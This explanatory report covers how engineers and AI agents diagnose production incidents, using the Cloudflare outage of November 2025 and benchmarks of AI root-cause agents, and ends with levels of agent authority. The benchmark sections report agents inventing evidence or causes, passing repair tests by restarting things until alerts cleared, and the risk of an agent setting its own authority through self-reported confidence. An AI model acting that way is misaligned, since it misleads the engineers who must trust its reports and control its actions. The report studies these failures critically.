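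The thesis covers one outage of about an hour at one company, so it shows that engineers use these rules but not how often the rules succeed. In *Approaching Overload*, Grayson (2019) traced hypotheses through the chat logs of four other incidents. She found that engineers filled gaps in their understanding of their systems as they investigated, and that the search was harder when effects appeared far from their source. She chose cases that involved overload and were difficult to diagnose, so everyday incidents may be easier to investigate.

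### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), gave a detailed account of the company's worst outage since 2019 in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

The Cloudflare outage began with a change to database permissions, made as part of an effort to improve security. The change unintentionally caused one database query to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used that query to build a file for its bot management software, which estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, and the software could accept up to 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed. Because the software ran inside Cloudflare's core proxy, the program that handles customers' web traffic, visitors to many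 websites saw error pages.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Since first errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions | 23 minutes before |
| 11:28 | First errors reach customers | 0 |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating | 4 minutes |
| 13:05 | A bypass for two services reduces the impact | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger | 2 hours 9 minutes |
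| 14:24 | They stop producing new files, and a test with an old one succeeds | 2 hours 56 minutes |
| 14:30 | A good file goes out worldwide and most traffic recovers | 3 hours 2 minutes |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal | 5 hours 38 minutes |

The engineers first suspected an attack that floods a network with traffic from many machines at once. There had recently been a series of very large attacks, and the errors kept stopping and starting, which Prince calls very unusual for an internal fault. Then Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran entirely on another company's equipment. Some of the team concluded that an attacker might be targeting both Cloudflare's network and the status page.

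The status page had failed by coincidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such a coincidence was 1 in 1,000 and the chance that an attacker would also bring down the status page was 1 in 5. An engineer who started at 10 to 1 against an attack should then have moved to 20 to 1 in favor, so suspecting an attack would have been reasonable even though there wasn't one.

The stopping and starting misled the engineers for a different reason. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only some of the database machines had received the permission change. Each new file was good or bad depending on which machine produced it, and the network recovered or failed accordingly. An ordinary internal fault would rarely behave like this, but this one was almost certain to. The engineers could not weigh the pattern correctly until someone thought of the right hypothesis.

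Several observations counted against the attack theory, though Prince doesn't single out one that ended it. Customers on the newer version of the proxy received errors, while those on the older version received none but had every bot score drop to zero. A broken bot management file, unlike a flood of traffic, would produce that difference. When engineers routed two services around the current proxy at 13:05, the errors fell, which also pointed to the proxy. The successful test with an old file confirmed the explanation.

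Outside monitoring provided weaker evidence. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the failures produced errors that indicate trouble inside a server rather than in the network connection. That helps rule out a broken network, but not a flood of traffic, which can also overwhelm servers.

The timeline of the Cloudflare outage suggests that engineers were delayed in finding the cause because they first focused on a symptom. For the first hour and a half, they concentrated on a storage service called Workers KV, which was failing only because it depended on the proxy, and tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts to help it recover. Cloudflare's debugging tools added to the confusion by using so much processing power on the errors that they slowed down responses. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz argues in *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* that the team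 would surely have found the cause much faster if the status page had stayed up, and he may be right.

Allspaw's rules fit the case quite well. The third rule, which favors recent events, led to the attack theory. The first rule would have led to the right answer, since the permission change came only 23 minutes before the first errors. But the connection was hard to see because the change was in a database several steps away from the proxy and took effect gradually.

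### What people know and telemetry doesn't show

A change record may show that someone altered database permissions at 11:05 but not why. An engineer who knew that Cloudflare was moving queries from a shared account to individual ones could have guessed which queries might start behaving differently.

Business events are often missing too. A surge in orders looks the same on a graph whether it comes from an advertising campaign or a fault that submits every order twice, and someone in marketing could say which in one message. In his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, mentions an incident that happened because somebody came *back* from vacation. He doubts that an AI system would find such a cause, because nothing would prompt it to ask.

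People also know who owns what. At Etsy, the responders traced the problem to the blog, brought in a member of the team that ran it a few minutes later, and decided to take the post down. People also know whose word to trust. Allspaw's colleague Beth Adele Long says in Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, a Q&A with both of them, that responders give more weight to an engineer with five years on a system than to a new hire. They are also more skeptical of a colleague who is always confident and often wrong.

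Experienced engineers know which dashboards mislead. Hochstein describes a graph of processor use that looks normal because it combines many containers, even though one of them is badly overloaded. He also warns that a fault every employee can reproduce may not affect any customers, because many services give employees new features early. Companies sometimes check Downdetector, a public site where users report outages, to find out whether their customers are having trouble.

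Engineers write down some of this knowledge. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for incident tools, highlights the reports they write during and after incidents. These reports record their observations and connections between services that telemetry often misses. An agent can use them, along with staff lists and sales calendars, if it has access and somebody keeps them up to date. No engineer has all of the knowledge either, and Hochstein observes that nobody understands the whole system.

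### Common ground

Responders therefore have to combine what they know. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) set out three requirements for working together. People must be able to predict one another's actions fairly well ("interpredictability"). They need common ground, which is their shared relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. They must also be able to redirect one another when conditions change.

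Engineers need to be predictable to one another for diagnosis as well as for teamwork. Suppose one engineer restarts the payment servers without telling anyone, just as another turns off a feature. Errors fall, and the second engineer concludes that the feature was at fault. If each had known the other's plan, they could have made the changes one at a time and seen the effect of each.

Common ground also lets engineers communicate briefly. "Rolling back payment" is a complete message to someone who knows which release the speaker means, why the team suspects it, and what evidence to save first. A newcomer needs all of that explained. Klein and colleagues argue that people must constantly repair common ground because they see different data and interpret events differently, and that procedures and documentation cannot fully prevent breakdowns.

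In the most common breakdown they describe, one person assumes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know it and doesn't know to ask. The first person then takes the lack of questions as confirmation.

In one example from a flight simulator, researchers staged a fuel leak in one wing. The crew thought a faulty gauge was more likely than a leak. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make one wing lighter and the plane harder to control, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that fuel was really escaping. The plane was in fact handling badly, but the first officer was keeping it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak.

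The captain had chosen a good test, since a plane is much more likely to be unbalanced if it has a leak. But his question could get the same answer whether or not there was a leak. Asking "Is the plane unbalanced?" would have distinguished between the two hypotheses.

Keeping everyone informed takes time away from the investigation. ACM Queue describes how new responders join a call and ask for a briefing, which interrupts the people doing the diagnosis. Those people may then move to a private channel to concentrate, and everyone else loses track of their progress. Many companies appoint an incident commander to direct the response, but in a fast-moving outage the commander can become a bottleneck. NASA's shuttle controllers used a communication system that let people coming on duty listen in and catch up without interrupting anyone.

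### Fixation, fatigue and too many graphs

Fixation means holding on to an explanation after the evidence has turned against it. It can happen even to someone who accepts every new observation. An engineer who starts at 99 to 1 in favor of an attack, then makes two separate observations that are each eight times as likely under an internal fault, should still lean slightly toward an attack, at about 1.5 to 1. The mistake was being too sure at the start. People often do worse than this because they reinterpret the observations. Klein and colleagues describe people who explain away each surprise with a more elaborate story, which makes the misunderstanding worse. Language models can also fixate on an early idea, and a confident suggestion from a machine can make people fixate too.

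Colleagues with different views can help engineers find a cause. *Treating uncertainty as a first-class concern* (2023), a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, discusses a comparison by Jennifer Watts-Englert and David Woods of two space shuttle missions, one successful and one that ended in tragedy. Only the team on the successful mission followed a process that the researchers call cooperative advocacy, which brings diverse perspectives to bear on an uncertain problem. Two missions are too few to show that the process caused the different outcomes, especially as the researchers knew how each mission had ended.

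The case studies offer little evidence about fatigue, though it is an obvious problem for people who may have to start work at 3 a.m. The Etsy outage, for example, began just after 1 p.m. and lasted about an hour. Klein and colleagues include tiredness among the things teammates need to know about one another, and Long would like software to help incident commanders notice who has worked on an incident so long that they need a break.

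Some companies spread on-call shifts across time zones so that fewer people have to work at night. This adds handovers, during which engineers can also lose common ground. Klein and colleagues describe a flight to Miami that a dispatcher had rerouted around thunderstorms. The next air traffic control center put the plane back on its original route, and the captain agreed because he assumed that the controllers knew about the storms, but they did not have the full weather picture. The plane had to circle, ran low on fuel, and flew through the storms to land. An engineer who takes over an incident can undo a colleague's precaution in the same way.

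Even a fresh and open-minded engineer can't check everything during an incident. If an incident could involve 40 services with five graphs each, and reading a graph takes 20 seconds, then reading them all takes 67 minutes, which is longer than the whole Etsy outage. Engineers therefore need rules of thumb for choosing where to look, and a poor choice wastes more time when each search is slow. Hochstein says he finds it very difficult to move between many dashboards while also writing his own queries.

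Finding the right troubleshooting guide is also slow. *TSG Suggester* (2026), a paper about a tool that recommends these guides, reports that a mature service accumulates hundreds of them and that engineers spend a substantial part of an incident looking for the right one. The tool's developers have an interest in emphasizing this problem, but Hochstein's experience is similar. An agent can run many of these searches at once and repeat them at any hour without tiring.

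## How often do AI agents find the right cause, and how do they go wrong?

In tests published in 2026, the best agents found the right cause in roughly half to three quarters of cases. Most of those cases were single faults that researchers had planted in demonstration systems. The same agents usually did much worse when faults were unfamiliar or occurred together.

### What an evaluation can show

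Zhao and colleagues sort evaluations of operations software into five grades.

| Grade | What the researchers did | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0: concept | Described a design without testing it | At most, that the design is feasible |
| E1: benchmark | Ran the system on a fixed set of problems with known answers, often faults injected on purpose | How systems compare, but not how they handle failures that arise naturally |
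| E2: production replay | Ran it on telemetry from real past incidents | Accuracy on a realistic mix of incidents, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3: deployment or user study | Gave it to working engineers | That people use it, but not that incidents go better |
| E4: controlled outcome | Planned a comparison on a live service and measured both recovery and harm | Whether it improves outcomes |

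The grade rises only when the experiment becomes more demanding to run, so a very capable agent tested only on benchmarks stays at E1. Each component gets its own grade. If a company collects telemetry in production but checks its language model's diagnoses only against old data, the diagnoses are at E2. The accuracy figure for Huawei's Log-Insight is at E2 because it comes from 11 past incidents. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, neither of the two systems that could alter a running service had E4 evidence.

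Replays of old incidents differ from live investigations, partly because whoever prepared the replay already knew how the incident ended. A replay of the payment incident might cover the half hour around the alert and the handful of services that turned out to matter, while the engineer on call had to decide that something was wrong and then pick those services out of hundreds. If the recording continues after the team undid the release, it also includes the drop in latency, which gives away the answer. An agent in a replay can't request a copy of the program's memory if nobody made one at the time. Incidents that nobody ever explained tend to be left out of replay collections because there is no answer to score against, so the remaining cases are probably easier than average.

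### Six older models and 16 ways to fail

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how agents reason about incidents. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated investigations, which took 228 days of computing time, using 300 recorded faults. Of these, 152 came from MicroSS, a system with 24 components and five types of fault, and 148 came from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop with 60 components and 15 types of fault.

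The researchers wanted to test reasoning alone, so they detected anomalies beforehand with familiar methods: the three-sigma rule for metrics, isolation forests for traces and Drain for logs. Each model received the resulting alerts and a map of how the components depend on one another and where they run. It had to return three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component, a type of fault and how the fault had spread.

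Six open models took part: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They worked in up to three ways. In the "straight-shot" workflow, the model read everything and answered at once. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and looking something up. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan, carried it out step by step and revised it along the way. (DeepSeek-R1 could not use the look-up tools, so it only did the straight shot.)

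The table gives the best score that any combination of model and workflow reached, which flatters the models somewhat.

| | MicroSS, first guess | MicroSS, any of three | Online Boutique, first guess | Online Boutique, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right component | 36% | 52% | 11% | 33% |
| *Random guessing* | *10%* | *30%* | *2%* | *5%* |
| Right type of fault | 42% | 73% | 10% | 25% |
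| *Random guessing* | *20%* | *60%* | *7%* | *20%* |
| Both right | 31% | 36% | 3.5% | 8.8% |
| *Random guessing* | *2%* | *6%* | *0.1%* | *0.4%* |

The 73% is only 13 percentage points better than chance, since three random guesses among five types of fault would include the right one 60% of the time. On the larger system, the best combination got both the component and the fault right at the first attempt in only about one case in 29.

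Investigating step by step often didn't help. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, had the right MicroSS component among its three guesses 31% of the time in the straight shot, 23% with ReAct and 5% with Plan-and-Execute, where 77% of its runs broke down before finishing. Larger models lost little, and some more often proposed a path that exists in the system, though not necessarily the one the fault took. Llama 3.3 proposed an existing path 78% of the time with Plan-and-Execute, up from 61%.

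Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, the models' accuracy in naming the component typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, their accuracy in naming the type of fault fell by up to 13 points. Without traces, they usually did better, and the share of answers with both parts right rose by as much as 6 or 7 points. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on calls between services and neglected other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. The test gave long lists of trace alerts to modest models, so the result is hardly a reason to stop tracing, but it fits Pham's finding that incomplete traces can be worse than none.

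To find out what went wrong, the researchers listed 16 reasoning failures and had a stronger model, GPT-5, look for them in 3,073 investigation records. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the records, and agreement on the labels was very high (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

| Kind of failure | The failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming a causal link without support; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; using a fallacy; contradicting oneself |
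| Knowledge of incidents | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a service when nothing singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| Procedure | Failing to update; treating an assumed result as real; speculating at length; stalling; making arithmetic errors |

The average record contained about five of the 16. Four of them were the best warnings of a wrong answer. Each of the four went with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers, and made a correct answer at least 45% less likely than when the failure was absent. In the payment incident they might look like this:

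- **Anchoring** is settling on one hypothesis early and neglecting the rest. The agent sees timeouts in checkout, decides that checkout is broken, and asks only about checkout from then on.
- **Stalling** is repeating a plan or a line of reasoning without progress. The agent announces for the fourth time that it will examine the payment service, and still hasn't.
- **Arbitrary choice of evidence** is picking alerts with no sensible system. The agent builds its case on a few routine warnings and passes over the memory graph that has been climbing since the release.
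- **Failure to update** is keeping a claim after a result has contradicted it. The agent learns that checkout is fast whenever it doesn't call payment, and its final answer still blames checkout.

Anchoring and failure to update are together much the same as fixation in engineers. The figures show only a correlation between these failures and wrong answers, and a hard case could easily produce both. Two other failures, relying on weak evidence and blaming the component with the symptom, were associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three hypotheses, which led models that already had the right answer to add two poorly supported guesses.

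All six models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. The biggest has 104 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the researchers chose models that a company could run on its own machines. The accuracy figures therefore don't show what current agents can do. The list of failures is more relevant today, because newer models still show several of them.

### From 11% to more than half

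Stronger models also did poorly in early tests. OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 335 failures with their logs, metrics and traces. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model solved about 11% of them, even with an agent built for the purpose. Agents did similarly on the broader set of tasks in *ITBench* (Jha et al.), where they resolved 11.4% of the scenarios for reliability engineers.

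ClickHouse, which sells a database for telemetry, ran a smaller experiment that people often cited in arguments about replacing on-call engineers. In *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, Palacin and Brown (2025) gave several models telemetry from a demonstration shop with four planted problems. InfoQ's *Report Finds LLMs Not Yet Ready to Replace SREs in Incident Management* describes the results. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 quickly found a payment failure that affected customers of a certain loyalty level. Models needed hints from a person to find problems with a cache and with the product catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to pursue one line of reasoning without exploring others. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up a cause and then looked for proof of it. GPT-5 came out during the study and did about as well as o3, with less text.

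Each investigation in the ClickHouse experiment took one to 45 minutes and cost from $0.10 to nearly $6. The planted problems were easier to spot than real ones, but the researchers also used a single simple prompt with no tuning. By late 2026 the experiment is mostly of historical interest, but ClickHouse still largely agrees with its conclusion. In *AI SRE agents*, a company page updated in July 2026, Brown still recommends keeping a person in the loop.

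Few studies compare AI agents with engineers. InfoQ describes one by Tomasz Szandała, who staged eight failures in a small online shop. With plain instructions, the models of the time scored between 44% and 58%, while engineers scored 62%. With better prompts, the models scored between 60% and 74%, while engineers scored over 80%. Since experienced engineers also missed a sizable share of the causes, it is unreasonable to expect a perfect score from an agent.

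Scores have since risen a good deal. The clearest series comes from ITBench-AA, a set of 59 incidents adapted from ITBench. Each is a recorded snapshot of a system that runs on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. The agent searches the snapshot and lists the root causes. If it misses any, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct. An agent that lists the only root cause and a component that was not at fault scores 0.5, so an overall score of 50% does not mean that the agent solved half the incidents.

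When Artificial Analysis and IBM released *ITBench-AA* (2026) in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, then Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The benchmark has only 59 incidents, so the gap between first and second place is too small to show which model is better. The top score rose nine points in six months, probably because the models improved, since the launch rules give every model the same tools and surrounding software.

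Other tests used live systems. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) set 90 problems in which an agent had to diagnose a fault and then repair it. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 72.6% of cases correctly and both diagnosed and repaired 60.7%. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) scored only the repair, which had to keep working under continued traffic and, where relevant, after a restart. The best of ten agent configurations passed 64.3% of the time on 20 tasks.

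| Source | Date in 2026 | Task | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | May | List the root causes from a snapshot | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% |
| Clark and colleagues | May | Diagnose a live fault | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | October | Repair a live fault | Best of ten configurations | 64.3% |
| Artificial Analysis | November | List the root causes from a snapshot | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% |

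The scores can't be ranked against one another because each test counts success differently. The gap between AI agents and human experts also varies by task. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs in which human administrators safely fixed 93.4% of problems and the best automated method fixed 17.9%.

AI models have generally improved faster than these figures might suggest. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025, is now as much as 27 hours for public models, and doubles about every 3.6 months. Those are largely software tasks whose answers a program can check, and skill at them does not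 transfer evenly to other work. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol but is not in the top three on ITBench-AA. It took an average of 12.9 steps per incident, fewer than any other model listed there.

Taking more steps doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps in May and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 scored 46% with 31. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes, or to name the program that the testers had used to inject the fault. Naming that program lowers the score, even though it did in a sense cause the fault.

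### Model, tools or experience?

An agent's score depends on its model and on the software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness supplies the tools, instructions and any stored knowledge, and controls what information reaches the model. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested several combinations of model and harness on OpenRCA and another benchmark, RCAEval. Its results can be used to trace how OpenRCA scores rose from 11%.

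| What changed | Agent | Right on the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point in 2025 | OpenRCA's own agent with the best model of the time | about 11% |
| Newer model | The same agent with GPT-5.5 | 31.8% |
| General coding agent instead of a specialized one | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 44.9% |
| Diagnostic instructions and tools added | Codex with OpsHarness, before any learning | 42.6% |
| Experience of the same systems added | Codex with OpsHarness, after learning | 58.0% |

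The last two figures are averages over OpenRCA's three systems, and the rows below the first cover only the most recent fifth of the cases, so the differences between rows are approximate. Even so, the model, the agent software and the stored experience each seem to have made a large difference. The instructions and tools alone made no difference for GPT-5.5 on OpenRCA. They helped weaker models more. DeepSeek-V4, for example, rose from 20.3% to 31.6% over both benchmarks.

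A general coding agent beat one designed for incidents. Huang, Lyu and colleagues attribute this to years of work on general skills such as planning, recovering from errors and keeping track of a long task. The specialized agent also did much worse outside the benchmark its makers had designed it for. With GPT-5.5, its score fell from 31.8% on that benchmark, OpenRCA, to 1.9% on RCAEval.

OpsHarness is an add-on that learns from past cases. After each diagnosis, it receives the confirmed cause, compares successful and failed investigations, and proposes new rules. It keeps a rule only if the rule helps on the cases it came from and does no harm on others. One failed diagnosis shows why learning from past cases matters. When a telecom system slowed down, the agent blamed a counter of network errors on one machine because that counter had jumped the most. An engineer who knew the system would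 have ignored the counter, because it always jumps under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in a container whose readings had risen only modestly, from almost nothing.

Across four models and both benchmarks, a general agent found the right cause 36.1% of the time, and OpsHarness raised this to 59.0%. OpsHarness's developers ran the comparison themselves, with few test cases. Only about 11 came from the telecom system, so one case changes that system's score by about nine points. The agent had also learned from the earlier 80% of cases on the same systems. A company installing an agent for the first time has no such record, so it should expect results closer to those from before the agent learned.

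Other tests also suggest that an agent's performance has several causes. On SREGym, Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 61.5% of cases inside Stratus, an agent built for operations, and 72.6% inside Claude Code. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Kimi K2.5 inside Stratus lowered the rate to 40.4%. A team writing for CNCF (2026) gave one model the same alert with and without runbooks, the written procedures for known problems. The model scored 4.6 out of 5 with runbooks and 3.6 without. The test covered only one alert, but the team also reports that its runbooks' rules about what to exclude had helped more than any change of model.

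The choice of test can matter more than all of this. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 72.6% of SREGym's problems but scored only 26.8% in the comparison by Huang, Lyu and colleagues.

### Right answers on weak evidence

An agent can name the right service without having worked out what happened. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) checks both the answer and whether the agent collected the evidence that the diagnosis requires. Fu and colleagues report its results as 0.76 for accuracy but only 0.38 for complete evidence. A guess based on which service usually breaks will often be right on a benchmark, but during an incident it gives the engineer no way to check the answer.

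In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in 5,000 recorded investigations. For each fault, they worked out the true path from the faulty service to the symptom and compared it with the path the agent reported. Agents were better at listing the affected services than at saying which had affected which, and they did worse on longer paths. The researchers also cite OpenRCA 2.0, in which 76.0% of agents named a correct service but only 61.5% followed a path that the evidence supported.

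In successful investigations, the agent used each result to choose the next query, while in failed ones it drifted to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. In one failure, the agent reached the faulty service at step 37 but left after a few steps without opening its metrics. It then went back to the service with the symptom and blamed it.

Riddell and colleagues saw similar failures in much weaker models. On SREGym, every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure it was looking for. Several times an agent found evidence of the real cause but discarded it because it was unrelated to the distraction the agent was already pursuing. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran all of OpenRCA on five models and found that the weaker and stronger models made the same main errors. Better prompts alone didn't remove these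 errors.

Software that checks the agent's work seems to help more. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that ties an agent's claims to evidence and verifies its conclusion. It raised accuracy in every combination they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. They also found that agents with different models in the same framework failed in more similar ways than agents in different frameworks, so a typical error is partly due to the framework.

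A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. When agents on SREGym had the cause wrong, they still fixed the problem 22% to 62% of the time, sometimes because a standard remedy happened to suit the symptom and sometimes because they kept trying. When they had the cause right, their repairs worked 68% to 89% of the time.

### Where success on injected faults may not carry over

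Many benchmarks inject faults with tools that kill programs or drop network traffic, which is convenient because the researcher knows the answer. Clark and colleagues object that these tools produce symptoms without an underlying defect, so the only true repair is to switch the tool off. They add that an agent could "solve" eight of 18 repair problems in ITBench by restarting things until the alert cleared. Real incidents more often involve a defect that someone introduced. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code or configuration caused 39.5% of serious incidents.

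Riddell and colleagues tested one fault at a time, as most benchmarks do. Tian and colleagues ran a live system for 90 minutes and injected about 60 faults during the first hour, so that around six were active at any time. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. It ran every two minutes, read the accumulated alerts and had 110 seconds to work. For each fault, the agent could earn a third of a point for grouping the alerts into an incident, another third for then finding the cause, and the last third for then repairing the fault.

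The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. An agent that grouped the alerts for every fault, located 24% of the causes and repaired nothing would score about the same. The agents tested grouped the alerts for many faults and located some of the causes, but rarely finished a repair while the fault was still active. No ordinary service has 60 faults in an hour, and Tian and colleagues say they intended the schedule as a stress test. One of their two models was Kimi K2.5, the weakest on SREGym. Still, the task is difficult because between 39% and 76% of alerts on the three systems they tested fitted more than one active fault.

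When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances to SREGym, such as a container that crashes and restarts, every agent's rate of correct diagnoses fell. Claude Code's dropped from 72.6% to 62.6%.

**Unfamiliar faults.** SREGym includes 34 problems from older benchmarks and 13 of kinds those benchmarks lack, such as failing hardware and overload that sustains itself. Without the disturbances, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the older problems but only 28.2% of the new kinds. The rates for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 were 57.8% and 15.4%. The figures for the new kinds are imprecise because there are only 13 problems, and Claude Code unexpectedly did better on them with the disturbances than without.

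When a disk began to return occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and no run proposed checking the disk. The self-sustaining overloads were caused by a bad application setting combined with a shortage of computing resources, and agents found one or the other but never both. An agent that learns from past incidents, as OpsHarness does, gets little help from its memory when a fault is new.

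A benchmark needs faults that leave evidence, because otherwise nobody could score the answers. Lu and colleagues started one of their tests from 103 incidents and kept the 57 in which the trouble had spread to another service and the telemetry supported every step of the path. On a real system, the data may be missing because nobody instrumented the decisive service. *Your AI SRE needs better observability, not bigger models* (Chawla, 2026) argues that agents fail more because of missing data than because of weak reasoning. ClickHouse, which published the argument, sells storage for such data, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The disk errors on SREGym are a partial counterexample, because the agents never asked for the readings that might have helped.

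Many alerts are false, and in those cases the right answer is that the service is healthy. Few tests include such cases. Fu and colleagues compared 13 benchmarks, including their own, and found that only ORCA-bench fully covers them. It has 195 healthy cases and 884 incidents. The weakest model on ORCA-bench made up an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) shows how F1, a common measure, can hide poor performance. The researchers gave models short log excerpts, half of them normal, and asked whether each was anomalous. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real anomalies caught. A program that always answers "anomaly" scores about 0.67 (2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1)), because half its alarms are real and it catches every anomaly. The two main models, both small, scored lower, averaging 0.644 and 0.560. Claude Haiku 4.5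 rose from 0.566 to 0.695 when it also saw three similar past cases with their answers.

Testing agents on cases with no fault matters more when real incidents are rarer. In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts, suppose ten are real incidents, and an agent finds the right cause for seven and a wrong cause for three. If it also invents a cause for 18 of the 90 false alarms, an engineer receives 28 explanations, of which seven (25%) are correct. The same agent would score 70% on a benchmark made up entirely of faults.

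## Which decisions should stay with people?

An agent's capability (how well it investigates) is separate from its authority (what it may do without asking anyone). Even an agent that is almost always right can delete a database if it has permission to. If an agent can only write a report, its mistakes do limited damage, even if it is wrong half the time. Zhao and colleagues distinguish five levels of authority, based on the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision.

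| Level | What the system may do | What people do | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analytic | Score or rank data that someone supplies | Interpret the result and act | Valid data, calibrated scores |
| L1: copilot | Retrieve, summarize, explain, recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out every action | A source for each claim, stated uncertainty |
| L2: read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries | Approve conclusions and make all changes | Read-only tools, query budgets, an audit record, a stop rule |
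| L3: supervised operator | Prepare a limited change, or carry it out after approval | Authorize each change | Checks beforehand, preview, approval, rollback |
| L4: bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions from an approved list | Set the policy and review exceptions | Fixed limits, small trials, checks afterwards, a kill switch |

In this scheme, a system's level depends on what it is allowed to do, not on how well it can diagnose faults. A simple program that restarts a crashed process under a fixed rule belongs at L4 even though it can't diagnose anything, while an agent that can follow a fault through 40 services belongs at L2 if it has read-only access. More evidence can increase the agent's confidence in its diagnosis, but it never adds to the list of permitted actions. If a company let an agent act whenever its confidence passed, say, 95%, the agent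 would partly control its own authority, because it produces that figure itself.

The levels draw on human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Earlier researchers had ranked automation on a single ten-step scale, with human control decreasing at each step. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. An investigation agent might gather telemetry unsupervised, do most of the analysis and suggest a repair, but be unable to make it. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to consider first how a given combination of levels affects the people involved, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes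 would be.

The five levels put everything back on one scale, which is convenient for granting permissions but gives little guidance on decisions that don't change the system, such as how serious an incident is.

### What 22 systems were allowed to do

On this scale, the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited divide into 14 copilots, six read-only investigators and two systems at L4. None was at L3, where a person approves each change, although that is probably the arrangement many companies would choose first. (Google's repair system works partly this way, but it is not one of the 22.)

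Nissist, one of the two L4 systems, works from troubleshooting guides. It carries out the steps its tools support and passes the rest to the on-call engineer. Its evaluation, a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, did not examine what happens when a step has to be undone.

The other is Stratus, which also took part in the SREGym tests. It can undo its own repairs, and its developers offer a conditional guarantee that its changes will not leave the service worse off. The guarantee assumes that nothing else is changing the system at the same time, that undoing an action restores the earlier state, and that the risk of each step has a limit. The first assumption is hard to meet in a real incident, when several engineers and the automatic scaling software may be making changes. Stratus's developers have tested it only on benchmarks.

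None of the 22 systems has been tested in a controlled comparison on a live service. The only such result Zhao and colleagues found anywhere came from Narya, an older system that predicts which machines are likely to fail and takes preventive steps from a short list. Its developers measured outcomes in production over 15 months. There is less evidence for agents with more authority, because testing an agent's changes on a live service exposes customers to its errors. So as of August 2026, when the survey's search ended, the published research could not show whether giving a language-model agent write access shortens incidents.

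### Severity, suspects and sufficient evidence

An incident's severity rating determines whom the company wakes and what other work stops. Software can count failed requests faster than any engineer, so an agent should at least propose the rating. But a 2% failure rate at checkout on the busiest shopping day can matter more than a 30% failure rate in an internal reporting tool, and the agent may lack that business context. Rating an incident too high wakes a few people unnecessarily, while rating it too low leaves customers waiting for help that nobody has sent. A sensible rule would let the agent raise the severity by itself but require a person to lower it, as long as the agent doesn't raise it so often that engineers stop paying attention.

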